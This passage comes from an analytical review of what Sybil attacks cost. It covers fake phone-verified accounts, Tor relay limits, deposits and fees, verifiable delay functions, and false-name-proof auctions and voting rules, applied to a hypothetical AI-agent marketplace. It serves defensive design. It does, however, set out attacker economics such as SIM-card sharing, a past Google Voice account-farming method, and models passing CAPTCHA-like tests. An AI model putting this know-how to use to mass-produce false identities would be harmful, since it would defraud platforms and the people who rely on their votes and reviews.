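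Maleki and colleagues chose this study because they knew of no other peer-reviewed source that reported all the prices they needed for one real system. An attacker could buy a code to verify one account for $0.14, or buy SIM cards in bulk for $0.14 to $0.42 each. Maleki and colleagues assumed that a SIM card could verify five accounts, since 58% of abusive accounts used phone numbers shared by at least five accounts. An email address and a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, added about half a cent per account.

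Separate codes for 60 accounts would cost $8.74, while twelve shared SIM cards would cost $5.38 at the highest card price and $2.02 at the lowest. A defender who assumed one number per account would therefore overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. With the cheapest cards, sharing saves money once a card serves two accounts, so only a limit of one account per number would remove the saving. With the most expensive cards, sharing saves money only once a card serves four accounts, so a limit of three is enough.

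Maleki and colleagues then changed one thing at a time and let the attacker choose its cheapest option again after each change. The table gives their results for 60 accounts and $0.42 cards.

| Change | Attacker's cost for 60 accounts | Honest user's cost for one account | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.38 | 14.6 cents | 1.62 times |
| One cent more for each account | $5.98 | 15.6 cents | 1.56 times |
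| One cent more for each code | $5.38 | 15.6 cents | 1.74 times |
| One cent more for each SIM card | $5.50 | 14.6 cents | 1.59 times |
| At most four accounts per number | $6.64 | 14.6 cents | 1.32 times |
| At most three accounts per number | $8.74 | 14.6 cents | None |

Raising the price of codes is regressive because honest users pay it, while the attacker buys cards instead. Charging more for every account does reduce the overestimate, but only with a large increase. Reducing it to 1.2 times this way would raise the cost of an honest account to 33.6 cents, 2.3 times its original level.

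Market prices partly support the model. The cheapest accounts sold for 8.5 cents, well below the 14.6 cents that an account with its own code would cost. Merchants must have spread the cost of a number over several accounts or found something cheaper than a code, and Thomas and colleagues found evidence of both. Fewer than 30% of the phone numbers in their data were used for only one account. One method, since blocked, started with a free texting service that gave out a new phone number for each solved CAPTCHA. The registrant used that number to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, Google's internet telephone service, and registered five Google accounts with each. Solving CAPTCHAs cost $0.70 per thousand, and one was enough for 25 verified accounts. This method produced 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January.

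Maleki and colleagues left free internet phone numbers out of their calculation because the study gave no comparable price, so their cost estimates are probably too high for the months when merchants could use these numbers. The overestimation factor is not necessarily too low, however, because free numbers would also reduce the cost of an account that shares no resources.

Google's response came close to testing a sharing limit. In January 2014 it blocked phone numbers available by solving a CAPTCHA, and allowed only one account for each remaining internet phone number it could recognise. It did the same for some Indian and Indonesian carriers. Account prices, which had fallen by 30% to 40%, returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, some merchants hit the registration limit. Because Google blocked the free numbers and tightened the limits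 at the same time, it is impossible to tell from the price recovery how much the limits contributed.

These limits also burdened legitimate users, an effect the model leaves out. At the most heavily abused Indian and Indonesian carriers, legitimate users made more than 90% of registrations. A household sharing one phone would have run into the same limit as a merchant.

The result depends on how many accounts one phone number can verify. The calculation assumes five per SIM card, which is a lower bound on the reuse that Thomas and colleagues observed, and Google does not publish its limit. If a number could verify only three accounts, the $0.42 card would offer no discount. Maleki and colleagues also tried newer code prices, averaged across platforms, of $0.26 for the United States and $0.10 for the United Kingdom, but kept the old SIM prices because they could not find a complete current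 set. The overestimate then ranged from 1.18 to 4.32 times, so it does not depend on one old price, but its size at any company today is unknown.

### Relays in the Tor network

The second case is Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through relays, which are computers run by volunteers. An attacker with many relays can learn more about Tor's users, so the network limits how many relays can share an internet address. The limit was two until February 2023.

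The limit of two relays per IP address was expensive for honest operators. A Tor relay could not make full use of a modern processor, so an operator with a large server had to run many relays on it. The proposal *Increase the amount of allowed relays per IP address to 8* described servers that could run 128 to 192 relays, one for each processor thread. Such a server would need 64 to 96 addresses at two relays per address, but only four to six at 32 per address, which the proposal suggested as one option. *4 relays per IP address are allowed from now (Feb 2023) on* explained that IPv4 addresses had become scarce and expensive. The Tor Project raised the limit to four in February 2023 and, after studying the effects, to eight at the end of June, as it announced in *8 relays pers IP address are allowed from now* (2023).

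Maleki and colleagues calculated how these changes affected the cost of controlling a quarter of the "hidden-service directories", the relays that help users find websites reachable only through Tor. The network assigns directory positions per relay, not by bandwidth, so an attacker gains by adding relays. The median number of these relays in the two weeks before the first change was 2,814, so the attacker would need to add 938. Running them would take 469 addresses under a limit of two relays per address and 118 under a limit of eight.

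The effect on the total bill depends on r, the price of an address divided by the cost of running one relay. For a large number of relays, raising the limit from two to eight reduces the attacker's cost by a fraction that approaches

3r/(4(r + 2)).

The reduction is 25% if an address costs the same as running a relay, 54% if it costs five times as much and 68% if it costs 20 times as much. Maleki and colleagues considered address costs from a quarter of the cost of running a relay to 50 times that cost, and the reduction over that range runs from 8% to 72%. They found no documented cost of running a relay in the same unit as address prices, so the data don't show where Tor falls in that range.

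The formula shows a difficult trade-off for the Tor Project. The limit was raised because addresses were expensive, but the more an address costs relative to a relay, the more a higher limit helps an attacker. The change still makes sense if it attracts enough honest relays, since each one raises the number of relays that an attacker needs. The median number of directories rose from 3,921 in the second half of July 2023 to 4,336.5 in late August. At the August figure, the attacker's modelled cost was 16% higher than before the changes if an address and a relay cost the same, but 28% lower if an address cost five times as much as a relay, and 51% lower if it cost 20 times as much. Maleki and colleagues do not attribute the growth to the new limit, and the counts may include an attacker's relays.

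Neither case shows that anyone carried out the attack or what it would really have cost. The model assumes that an attacker can buy any number of addresses or SIM cards at a fixed price and that the system accepts every identity. It leaves out detection and, for Tor, the bandwidth that relays must provide. The sharing calculation is therefore most useful for correcting an estimate that wrongly assumes separate resources, and researchers have to look at the market to find out what attackers actually pay.

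### What fake verifications cost

The largest source of market prices is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025). It records the daily price of receiving a verification code by text message, for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. A customer picks a platform and a country, and the vendor receives the text on one of its own numbers and passes on the code, so the customer does not need a phone.

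According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten, preferring those that published both prices and stock without a login. The study's year of data came from four vendors, SMSActivate, 5Sim, SMShub and SMSPVA, according to The Jerusalem Post. SMSPVA objected to the researchers calling it a "gray market" operator and said that its customers included testers and people protecting their personal data. The index therefore measures the price of a service that attackers can buy, though some buyers have other purposes.

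In *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the University of Cambridge reports on a study covering 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025. A verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification.

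Prices also varied by platform. The global average was $0.08 for Meta and Shopify, $0.10 for X, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 for Amazon. Messaging apps cost far more, at $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Roozenbeek, a co-author of the study, suggested that stricter vetting by messaging apps might explain part of the difference.

Another explanation is that WhatsApp and Telegram tie an account to a visible phone number, so someone posing as a local voter needs a local number. A Facebook account registered in Russia, by contrast, can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered. In the sharing model, an attacker chooses the cheapest resource that a system accepts, so an agent marketplace that takes phone numbers from every country has to plan for attackers who pay the Russian or British price. Japan's identity rules would protect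 the marketplace only if it accepted Japanese numbers alone.

The same difference may explain how prices changed before elections. The analysis covered eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. In the countries about to vote, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but prices for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram showed no link to elections. Increased demand from influence campaigns would produce this pattern, since only the messaging apps require local numbers. However, the index records vendors' asking prices, not who bought, so legitimate campaigning or vendors' expectations could also have raised prices.

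Vendors can sell verifications for a few cents because they share resources too. Dek told the university that "One SIM card can be used for hundreds of different platforms". Vendors recover the price of the card from apps in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from selling the same number for less popular ones. Maleki and colleagues' model covers only one service at a time, so it leaves out this saving. If a new agent marketplace allowed only one account per number, vendors could still use each number once there and once on each of several hundred other platforms. The marketplace would probably be one of the less popular platforms, so sales for popular apps would already have covered the price of the card.

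TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* reports that police in Latvia seized about 40,000 SIM cards in October 2025 from a network linked to more than 49 million accounts. That is more than 1,200 accounts per seized card, but the ratio is not a reliable estimate of how many accounts shared each card. The accounts could have accumulated over the network's lifetime, and it could have used and discarded many other cards in that time.

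Attackers can also share existing accounts. COTSI's methodology page cites a NATO purchasing study in which €10 bought 200 comments, or five euro cents each. COTSI puts the typical price of one verification at about 50 US cents. At those prices, a vendor could not profitably register a new account for each comment, so it presumably uses the same accounts for many customers. Someone who needs 500 reviews once would then pay for 500 actions, so an estimate based on the price of creating 500 accounts would be much too high.

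### From a list price to an accepted identity

List prices can also understate the cost of an account, because a vendor's code does not always produce one. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. They attributed much of the gap to the type of number. Virtual numbers, which businesses can rent by the thousand, carry information that lets a platform recognise and refuse them. Numbers from physical SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from ordinary customers' numbers.

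If each attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average and so pays a/p for each accepted identity. At the US average of $0.26, an accepted account would cost $1.24 with the 21% provider and at most $0.29 with the 90% one. These figures are only illustrations, since the average covers many platforms and the test covered only Facebook. The formula also assumes that the vendor charges for failed attempts. If it refunds them, the attacker loses only its other costs for those attempts.

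Dek notes that some platforms ban the internet address behind a failed registration. At a success rate of 21%, an attacker has almost four failures for each success and may need a new address after each failure. Failures can also make the provider with the lower list price more expensive. A provider that charges 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 21% of the time costs 48 cents per account, while one that charges 30 cents and succeeds 90% of the time costs 33 cents.

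For shared credentials, the correction depends on whether a rejected identity uses up a place on the credential. Suppose the agent marketplace accepts only half of the false agents that an attacker tries to register with $20 credentials. The attacker then needs 1,000 attempts to get 500 agents accepted. If each rejection uses up one of a credential's ten places, the attacker has to buy 100 credentials instead of 50, and the bill doubles from $1,025 to $2,050. If the places become free again, the attacker still needs only 50 credentials and pays just $25 more, for the extra registration attempts. Rejecting false agents therefore adds very little to the cost of attack when the operator can try again with the same credential.

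A platform may also disable an identity after accepting it. The first 2,217 accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought all worked on delivery, but Google had disabled 68% of them within a month. At that rate, an attacker would need to buy about three accounts for each one that survived the month. Survival can depend on whether anyone complains. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that buys fake engagement to test platforms' defences, found that TikTok removed fake activity from posts the researchers reported directly, while similar activity remained on posts they had not reported.

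Sharing resources can make false identities easier to remove. Maleki and colleagues point out that a defender who can see which accounts use the same resource can group them, although a shared resource does not prove that the same controller runs them. The Tor proposal likewise argued that it would be trivial to detect operators who used a higher limit.

Suppose the marketplace has a 20% chance of recognising each false agent before the vote and bans every agent on the same credential when it recognises one. A credential with ten agents then has about an 11% chance of surviving, because all ten must go unrecognised. The attacker does better to put four agents on each credential, which costs an average of $12.33 for each agent that survives until the vote, compared with $25.06 for one agent per credential. Sharing still halves the cost per surviving agent, but without group bans it cut that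 cost almost tenfold.

Group bans are also riskier for honest companies. If the marketplace wrongly flags 1% of honest agents, a company that has ten agents on one credential has almost a 10% chance of losing all of them at once. The marketplace could reduce this risk by banning a group only after flagging two or more of its members, but an attacker could then put more agents on each credential.

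## What it costs to keep influence over time

The attacker in the marketplace example paid $1,025 for 500 false agents and a third of the votes. If the marketplace holds a ballot every month and charges nothing more, those agents can vote each time. The cost per ballot falls to about $85 after a year and $17 after five years.

In economics, a *stock* is something a buyer pays for once and keeps, and a *flow* is something that costs money in every period. Hardware, capital and an aged account (one with a long, clean history) are stocks. Electricity, monthly fees and a worker's attention are flows. The same resource can be either. An attacker who buys a server has a stock and a small flow of electricity bills, while one who rents it has only a flow. Limiting how fast newcomers can register delays when the attacker has 500 agents, but it doesn't turn a stock into a flow, because the agents still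 cost nothing to keep.

### Two theorems about lasting influence

The attacker in *Scarcity Is Not Enough* has to hold as much influence as s independent participants in each of T successive periods. The cost function C(s, T) is the least it must newly spend to do so, and it has three parts:

C(s, T) = stock(s) + flow(s, T) + h(s, T).

The stock is the initial purchase, the flow is all later spending on the resource, and h is the cost of coordinating the identities. It is natural to compare C with sT, the number of participant-periods. If each participant-period costs at least some fixed amount, C grows at least in proportion to sT. Lasting influence becomes cheaper per participant-period if the average cost, C/(sT), instead falls towards zero as attacks become larger and longer.

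Maleki and colleagues prove that the discount exists whenever a resource and the rule that rewards it have four properties:

- The owner can divide the resource among identities at no extra cost.
- Influence adds up, so that it depends only on the total amount of the resource.
- The owner can reuse the resource in the next period without new spending.
- The owner can transfer it from one identity to another.

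Stake, which is money that gives voting power while it is locked in an account, has all four. The proof constructs a cheap attack. Let r be the smallest amount that makes one identity active. The attacker buys s × r in the first period and divides it among s identities, which gives it the influence of s participants. It reuses the same resource in every later period, so the flow is zero and C(s, T) is at most sr + h(s, T). Dividing by sT gives r/T + h/(sT). The first term shrinks as T grows, and the proof assumes that the second vanishes too, because mining pools and staking services seem to coordinate at low cost. With r = $10, 500 agents cost $5,000, which is $10 per agent-month after one month and 83 cents after twelve.

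The other theorem gives three conditions under which there is no discount: each identity needs its own channel with a maximum rate of activity, activity on one channel cannot count for another identity, and nothing carries over to the next period. Each of the s identities then needs at least r of fresh resource in every period, so together they need at least sr per period and sTr over T periods.

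### Testing the assumptions

The first proof depends almost entirely on reuse. If an attacker buys 500 accounts that it can neither divide nor transfer, but that need no upkeep, its cost still does not grow with time. Maleki and colleagues conclude that cost can grow in proportion to sT only if the system uses a resource that lacks at least one of the four properties. Lacking one is not sufficient, because a system that prevents only division or transfer leaves the discount in place.

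The proof also counts only new spending, so money that stays locked for a year adds no cost after the first month. But the owner forgoes interest on that money. At an interest rate of i per period, the lost interest is i × r × s × T, which grows in proportion to sT. The theorem can therefore be wrong about economic cost even though it is right about spending. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) accordingly write in *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* that how cost grows depends on the economics of sustaining the resource as well as on its reusability.

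The second theorem's proof is short because the assumptions almost contain the conclusion. Finding a resource that satisfies those assumptions in practice is the difficult part.

### Making every identity pay again

A fee of φ per identity and period gives C(s, T) = sTφ. It also requires a payment system and ties agents to financial accounts, so in *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki and colleagues looked for an alternative. They found that a recurring requirement can fail in three ways: the attacker can reuse resources spent in an earlier period, share them among identities or meet the requirement with negligible effort. Asking each agent to sign a fresh message every period fails in the third way. In their test, one laptop core kept almost 80,000 identities active in a two-second window.

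Their own scheme uses a *verifiable delay function*, a calculation that takes a minimum time even on parallel hardware but that anyone can check in milliseconds. Each period has four steps:

1. A public service publishes an unpredictable random number.
2. Each agent hashes this number together with its public key and the number of the period. The result sets the agent's calculation.
3. The agent carries out a long series of squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before.
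4. The agent signs the answer and submits it before a deadline that is the same for everyone.

Each feature prevents a shortcut. Without the public key in the hash, one calculation would serve all 500 agents. The random number stops the attacker from doing the work in advance on a single processor. The common deadline meets Douceur's requirement that identities be tested simultaneously. If periods last an hour and agents have a few seconds to answer, removing the deadline would let one processor serve several hundred times as many identities.

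The chain of squarings limits the advantage of better hardware. Maleki and colleagues prove that C(s, T) is at least sT/A, counting only upkeep and measuring it in units of an honest machine's work in one period. Here A is the speed of the attacker's fastest hardware relative to the slowest honest machine. They estimate A at 2 to 8 for ordinary processors and about 28 for a hypothetical specialised chip. For the hash puzzles in Douceur's model, A is about 3,500 for a graphics card and 65 million for a Bitcoin-mining chip. The proof assumes that nobody can compute many answers together with less total work than computing them separately. Experiments with up to 1,000 identities showed no such saving.

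With 10,000 honest participants and hash puzzles, an attacker with one graphics card would hold 26% of the active identities. Under the delay function, if A is 7, the attacker would hold 6.5% with 100 processor cores and 41% with 1,000.

The cost is still very low. With a ten-second calculation every hour, the minimum cost that the theorem guarantees is less than one cent per identity per month. Five hundred false agents would need 72 fast cores for ten seconds of each hour. At the cloud price that Maleki and colleagues use, 1.6 cents per core-hour with a minimum charge of one minute, they would cost about $14 a month. A cost that grows in proportion to sT is therefore not enough to make an attack expensive. The scheme is more useful against attackers who need a vast number of identities at one moment, since a million would take about 143,000 cores at once.

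### When software can do the human's part

A person can attend to only a few things at a time and cannot save attention for later. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* therefore includes live human participation among the resources whose cost grows in proportion to sT. The cost grows this way only as long as the task requires a person.

Maleki and colleagues gave two kinds of timed test to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. In 300 trials, a model had eight seconds to match a distorted image to one of four candidates. The models succeeded 97% to 100% of the time and took 2.3 to 3.6 seconds on average. In published studies of similar tasks, people were 85% to 95% accurate and took three to seven seconds. In another 300 trials, the models had twelve seconds to continue a number sequence. They answered in under two seconds but got 75% to 78% right, against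 80% to 95% for people.

An attacker will hire a person or call a model, whichever is cheaper. If a worker charges w per correct answer, and a model call costs a and succeeds with probability p, each passed test costs the smaller of w and a/p. Suppose a worker charges two cents, while a model call costs a tenth of a cent and succeeds 97% of the time. A daily image test for 500 agents then costs $300 a month with workers and about $15 with a model, but the model's lower price saves nothing for an honest owner who answers by hand.

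Using a model also changes the limit on simultaneous answers. A model that needs 2.5 seconds per image can pass three tests before the deadline, so 1,000 identities need 334 connections at once. In the cost theorem, each connection counts as a separate channel. But one customer can often open many connections to a model provider, whereas hiring 334 people for the same eight seconds takes a lot of organisation.

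Maleki and colleagues accept this shift from wages to computing bills because their scheme does not aim to exclude AI. They prove that the number of connections grows in proportion to sT. To show that the cost in money grows the same way, they must also assume that every connection costs at least a fixed amount, and bulk discounts could undermine that assumption.

A task stays in the human class if the check depends on more than the answer, such as whether a person is present in a room. This is a lot to require in a system for agents, because people use agents partly so that they don't have to be there.

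### What an agent system could demand

The table compares five resources that a marketplace for agents could require.

| Resource | Can the attacker reuse it next period? | Can it change hands? | Can software supply it? | Cost of another period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Hardware yes, processor time no | Yes, anyone can rent it | Yes | Electricity or rent |
| Staked money | Yes | Yes, after the lock ends | Yes | Forgone interest and the risk of forfeiture |
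| Attested devices | Yes | Yes, by sale, rental or remote control | Yes, unless the device needs a touch or fingerprint | Power or rent |
| Rate-limited credentials | The credential yes, an unused allowance no | Yes, unless something ties it to a device or person | Yes | Nothing, unless the issuer charges for renewal |
| Live human participation | No | The attacker can hire other people | Yes, once a model passes the test | Wages or model calls |

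*Scarcity Is Not Enough* classes attested devices, suitably bound rate limits and human participation as having no discount. For devices, this is true of the number an attacker must operate in each period, but not of the money it spends. Suppose a marketplace accepts one daily login per phone. An attacker who buys 500 used phones at $40 each spends $20,000 in the first month and little more than the cost of electricity after that. The requirement is still valuable because $20,000 is a large initial cost and the phones can support at most 500 agents.

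Per-account rate limits do much less to curb an operator's influence. If each account can post ten reviews a day, an operator with 500 accounts can post 5,000. The limit helps only if the operator cannot get more accounts cheaply.

### A deposit or a monthly fee

Suppose that for each agent the marketplace could require a $50 deposit that the owner can reclaim at any time, a fee of $1 a month, or a single joining fee of $12. Money earns simple interest of 0.5% a month. The prices are invented, and the table leaves out all other costs.

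| Rule | 500 false agents for 1 month | For 12 months | For 24 months | One honest agent for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 refundable deposit | $125 | $1,500 | $3,000 | $3 |
| $1 monthly fee | $500 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $12 |
| $12 joining fee | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $12 |

The deposit ties up $25,000 of the attacker's money but costs the attacker no more than a fee of 25 cents a month. In general, a refundable deposit D at interest rate i costs the same as a fee of i × D per period. If a third of the votes is worth $4,000 over the year, the attacker makes $2,500 under the deposit and loses $2,000 under either fee. The joining fee protects best against a one-month attack, and the monthly fee protects best against an attack that lasts more than a year.

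The deposit is more effective against an attacker without savings. Borrowing $25,000 at 2% a month would cost $500 a month, the same as the fee.

A deposit also becomes much more effective if the marketplace can confiscate it. Let q be the chance that the marketplace identifies a false agent before its owner reclaims the deposit at the end of the year. The expected cost per false agent is then $3 + $50q, which equals the monthly fee's $12 total when q is 18%. If the marketplace wrongly confiscates 1% of honest deposits, an honest owner's expected cost rises only from $3 to $3.50. A deposit can therefore deter attackers at a much lower cost to honest users than a fee, if the marketplace can recognise false agents reasonably often.

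### Recurring spending and a one-off attack

If influence depends on a resource that anyone can rent, an attacker has to pay for it only while the attack lasts. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, derives what this means for the security budget of a blockchain. Let N be the amount of the resource that honest participants supply, c the hourly cost of one unit and p the total reward the system pays per hour. Honest participants join until there is no profit left, so

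Nc = p.

An outsider who brings A times the honest amount, with A greater than 1, has a majority. Holding it for t hours costs A × N × c × t. If a successful attack is worth V, the system is safe only when this cost exceeds V. Replacing Nc with p gives

p > V/(A × t).

Suppose a network of agents weights votes by computing power, and an attacker needs four hours and 1.25 times as much computing power as the honest participants. To deter an attack worth $4,000, the network has to pay honest participants more than $800 an hour, or about $7 million a year. It must keep paying because the attacker can choose any four hours. An attack worth ten times as much requires payments ten times as high. Budish shows that the attacker may also collect the system's rewards during the attack, which under ideal conditions reduces the attack's net cost to zero.

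Budish estimates that an attack on Bitcoin would cost three to four orders of magnitude more if the attacker also lost its capital. An attacker using rented cloud machines has no capital to lose, but one that has paid a deposit does.

Confiscation is difficult in a network without an operator. Participants need proof of who cheated, must get it before the cheat withdraws its money, and must then agree on the new balances. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) proves that a protocol can confiscate an attacker's deposit without harming honest participants if all honest depositors stay online, messages arrive within a known time and the attacker holds less than two thirds of the deposits. If honest participants may go offline, no protocol can guarantee such confiscation against an attacker with half of the resources. If messages may take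 arbitrarily long, an attacker with a third of the resources can escape confiscation.

A marketplace with an operator avoids the problem of agreement, but the operator still needs proof of cheating. In the protocol that Budish and colleagues designed, votes for conflicting records identify the keys that cheated. If 500 keys each post a favourable review, the reviews contain no such contradiction, so the operator would need other evidence that one party controls the keys.

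### Defences that cost honest users less than the attacker

A monthly fee or an hourly calculation places the same burden on honest users whether or not anyone attacks. *Resource burning*, in which participants prove that they have used up computing power or another resource, usually has the same drawback. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) introduces a version called Ergo that requires more resource burning during an attack.

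Ergo estimates the average time between honest arrivals. Each newcomer must do one unit of work, plus one for every identity that joined within the most recent interval of that length. Suppose one honest agent arrives every minute. Without an attack, it does one or two units of work. If an attacker adds 20 false agents a minute, every newcomer must do about 20 units, so the attacker does about 400 units a minute and the honest newcomer about 20.

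When the number of arrivals and departures passes an eleventh of the membership, Ergo also gives every member a one-unit puzzle at the same time and removes those who do not solve it in one round. Honest users' spending on entry charges and these purges grows roughly as √(TJ) + J, where T is here the attacker's spending per second and J is the rate at which honest users join. During a large attack, if the attacker spends 100 times as much, honest users have to spend only about ten times as much. *ToGCom* (2020), which describes a related defence, cites a proof that no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth.

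Honest arrivals are difficult to estimate because Ergo cannot identify which newcomers are honest. Gupta and colleagues prove only very loose limits on the error, with constants in the hundreds, but in experiments on several networks their estimates stayed within a factor of ten of the true value. In simulations, Ergo required up to 100 times fewer resources from honest users than earlier defences did.

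In Ergo, only arrivals and departures trigger a purge, so false agents in a network with stable membership can stay without paying again. Cost therefore does not always grow in proportion to sT.

The guarantee also depends on the attacker's share of computing power. Gupta and colleagues prove that false identities stay below a sixth of the membership if the attacker can solve at most an eighteenth of the puzzles in a round. They chose an eighteenth to simplify the analysis, and the method tolerates somewhat larger shares. But if 1,000 honest agents run on one core each, an attacker can exceed an eighteenth with 59 single-core machines. Renting those machines for a one-minute purge would cost about six cents at the illustrative price used earlier.

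## Rules that remove the gain from extra identities

Designers can also accept that identities are cheap and choose rules under which a second identity earns its owner nothing. Weighting reviews by money spent is one such rule. Researchers have looked for similar rules for auctions, votes, reputation and barter. Such rules exist, but most give up a desirable outcome, such as selling to the buyer who values the goods most or following the majority's choice.

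### Auctions

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) calls an auction *false-name-proof* if every bidder does best by bidding honestly under one name, whatever the other bidders do. In the paper's model, a bidder may use any number of names and the auctioneer cannot tell which names belong to the same bidder, but nobody can bid under another bidder's name.

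The standard design for auctions that accept bids on bundles of goods is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which picks the combination of bids with the highest total value. Each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the other bidders, which is the total value they could have had without it minus the value they get with it. If everyone has one name, honest bidding is always the best strategy.

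Suppose a seller offers two items, A and B. A rival values the pair at $10 and has no use for one item alone. An attacker values the pair at $8, so it loses if it bids honestly. Instead, it bids $9 for A under one name and $9 for B under another. The two bids total $18, which beats the rival's $10, so both win.

Without the first name, the best outcome for the remaining bidders would be to give the rival both items, worth $10. With the first name present, the remaining bidders get $9, the second name's bid for B. The first name therefore pays

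$10 − $9 = $1.

By the same calculation, the attacker also pays $1 under the second name. The pair therefore costs the attacker $2, for a gain of $6. If everyone had bid honestly, the rival would have won and paid $8, so the seller loses $6 and the items go to a buyer who values them less.

The attack works because VCG counts each name's bid as a benefit to someone else when it calculates the other name's price. A bidder who bid $18 for the pair under a single name would have paid $10 and lost $2.

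The attacker needs to know roughly what the rival will bid. If the rival valued the pair at $17, the two names would still win, but each would pay $8, for a total of $16. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) analyses bidders who face this uncertainty and gives examples of false names that help their owner and others that backfire. Agents probably face less uncertainty where a marketplace repeats similar auctions all day, because they can learn from earlier results. They may also be able to abandon a bad purchase. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers an attacker who drops some of its names after seeing the outcome, which is easy with disposable accounts unless bidders have to pay in advance.

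Changing the payment formula cannot solve the problem without sometimes selling to the wrong buyer. Yokoo and colleagues prove this with an argument that works with the same prices:

1. Suppose two separate, honest buyers value A and B at $9 each. An efficient auction sells to them and not to the $10 rival. Either buyer would also have won with a bid just above $1, so an auction that rewards honesty can charge each of them only about $1.
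2. Suppose instead that one buyer values each item at $9. It could pose as the two buyers and pay $2, so the auction can't charge it more than that under its own name.
3. A buyer who values each item at $4 can then claim to value them at $9 and get both for $2. An efficient auction would have sold the pair to the rival.

The simplest false-name-proof auction sells everything as one bundle, at the second-highest bid. An extra name cannot lower that price. But the two honest buyers in step 1 would lose to the rival, and the sale would create $10 of value instead of the possible $18. In *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), Yokoo and colleagues designed a false-name-proof auction that did better in simulations, though it does not guarantee an efficient result. Gafni and colleagues cite a proof that, under reasonable conditions, no false-name-proof auction of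 m items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the highest possible value. That limit is about 67% for two items and 18% for ten.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that false names never help in VCG itself if the goods are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan show in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* that it is enough for the other bidders' combined valuation to have diminishing returns, so that an item adds no more value to a large bundle than to a small one. A marketplace could therefore use VCG to sell hours of computing to agents that can use any number of hours and value each one no more than the last, but not safely if some agents need eight processors at once and get nothing from seven. Yokoo and colleagues' proof also requires the auction to reject bids that violate its condition, because one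 such bid can make false names profitable for another bidder.

*Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) proposes checking only some identities. After seeing the bids, the auctioneer tests whether selected groups of them came from different participants, and discards some bids from any group that fails. In the example, checking the two winning names would be enough. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) suggests that combining rules with other techniques in this way is perhaps the most promising approach, partly because organisations that want many users avoid burdensome checks. For AI agents, the check would have to compare the principals behind them, and it would still miss collusion and hijacked agents.

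### Votes

Free identities damage voting even more. For a choice between two options, the best false-name-proof rule chooses an option if it receives every vote and otherwise flips a coin. It would flip a coin after a 100-to-1 vote, just as it would after a tie, because any rule that responded to the margin would reward a voter for casting more votes under extra identities.

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found a much better rule for identities that cost something. The first vote is free and each further vote costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If the leading option has x votes and the other has y, with at least one vote each, the leader wins with probability

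min{1, 1/2 + c(x − y)}.

An extra vote raises an option's chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. With c = 0.15, an option that leads by 5 votes to 2 has a 95% chance of winning. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other false-name-proof rule follows the majority more closely, among rules that treat both options alike and never penalise anyone for voting once.

Chance affects the outcome only when the margin is below 1/(2c) votes. Such close results become rarer as the number of voters grows, so with enough voters the rule almost always picks the majority's choice. The number of voters needed depends on the stakes. The table applies the rule to a marketplace vote worth up to $4,000 to some voters.

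| Cost of another identity | c | Margin at which the leader is certain to win | Leader's chance at 600 votes to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.0000125 | 40,000 votes | 50.25% |
| $2 | 0.0005 | 1,000 votes | 60% |
| $20 | 0.005 | 100 votes | 100% |

When identities cost $2, the choice of a 600 to 400 majority wins only slightly more than half the time. The marketplace must also set c no higher than the lowest price any voter pays for an identity. If a company with unused places on a shared $20 credential can add an agent for five cents, the first row applies. Wagman and Conitzer's example of a cost is the effort of solving a CAPTCHA, which software can now do for a fraction of a cent.

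The rule also assumes that voters act alone. Suppose that c is 0.15 and the vote is tied at 2 to 2. If both supporters of one option agree to add a vote, their chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. To prevent this, a rule has to respond much more weakly, and the best one that Wagman and Conitzer found gives the leader a probability of

min{1, 1/2 + c/y + c/(y + 1) + … + c/(x − 1)}.

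With votes split 5 to 2, the leading option's chance of winning falls from 95% to 66%. At 600 to 400 it is 56%, even with c at 0.15, because the sum depends on the ratio of the votes and hardly at all on the number of voters. If c is 0.1 and each option has the support of at least a third of the population, the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

The weaker rule may be the relevant one for agents, because they could negotiate and enforce such a deal in software. Rules for votes with more than two options are also harder to find. Wagman and Conitzer found a best rule for three options, assuming that voters care only about their first choice, but no general rule for four or more.

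### Restarting under a new name

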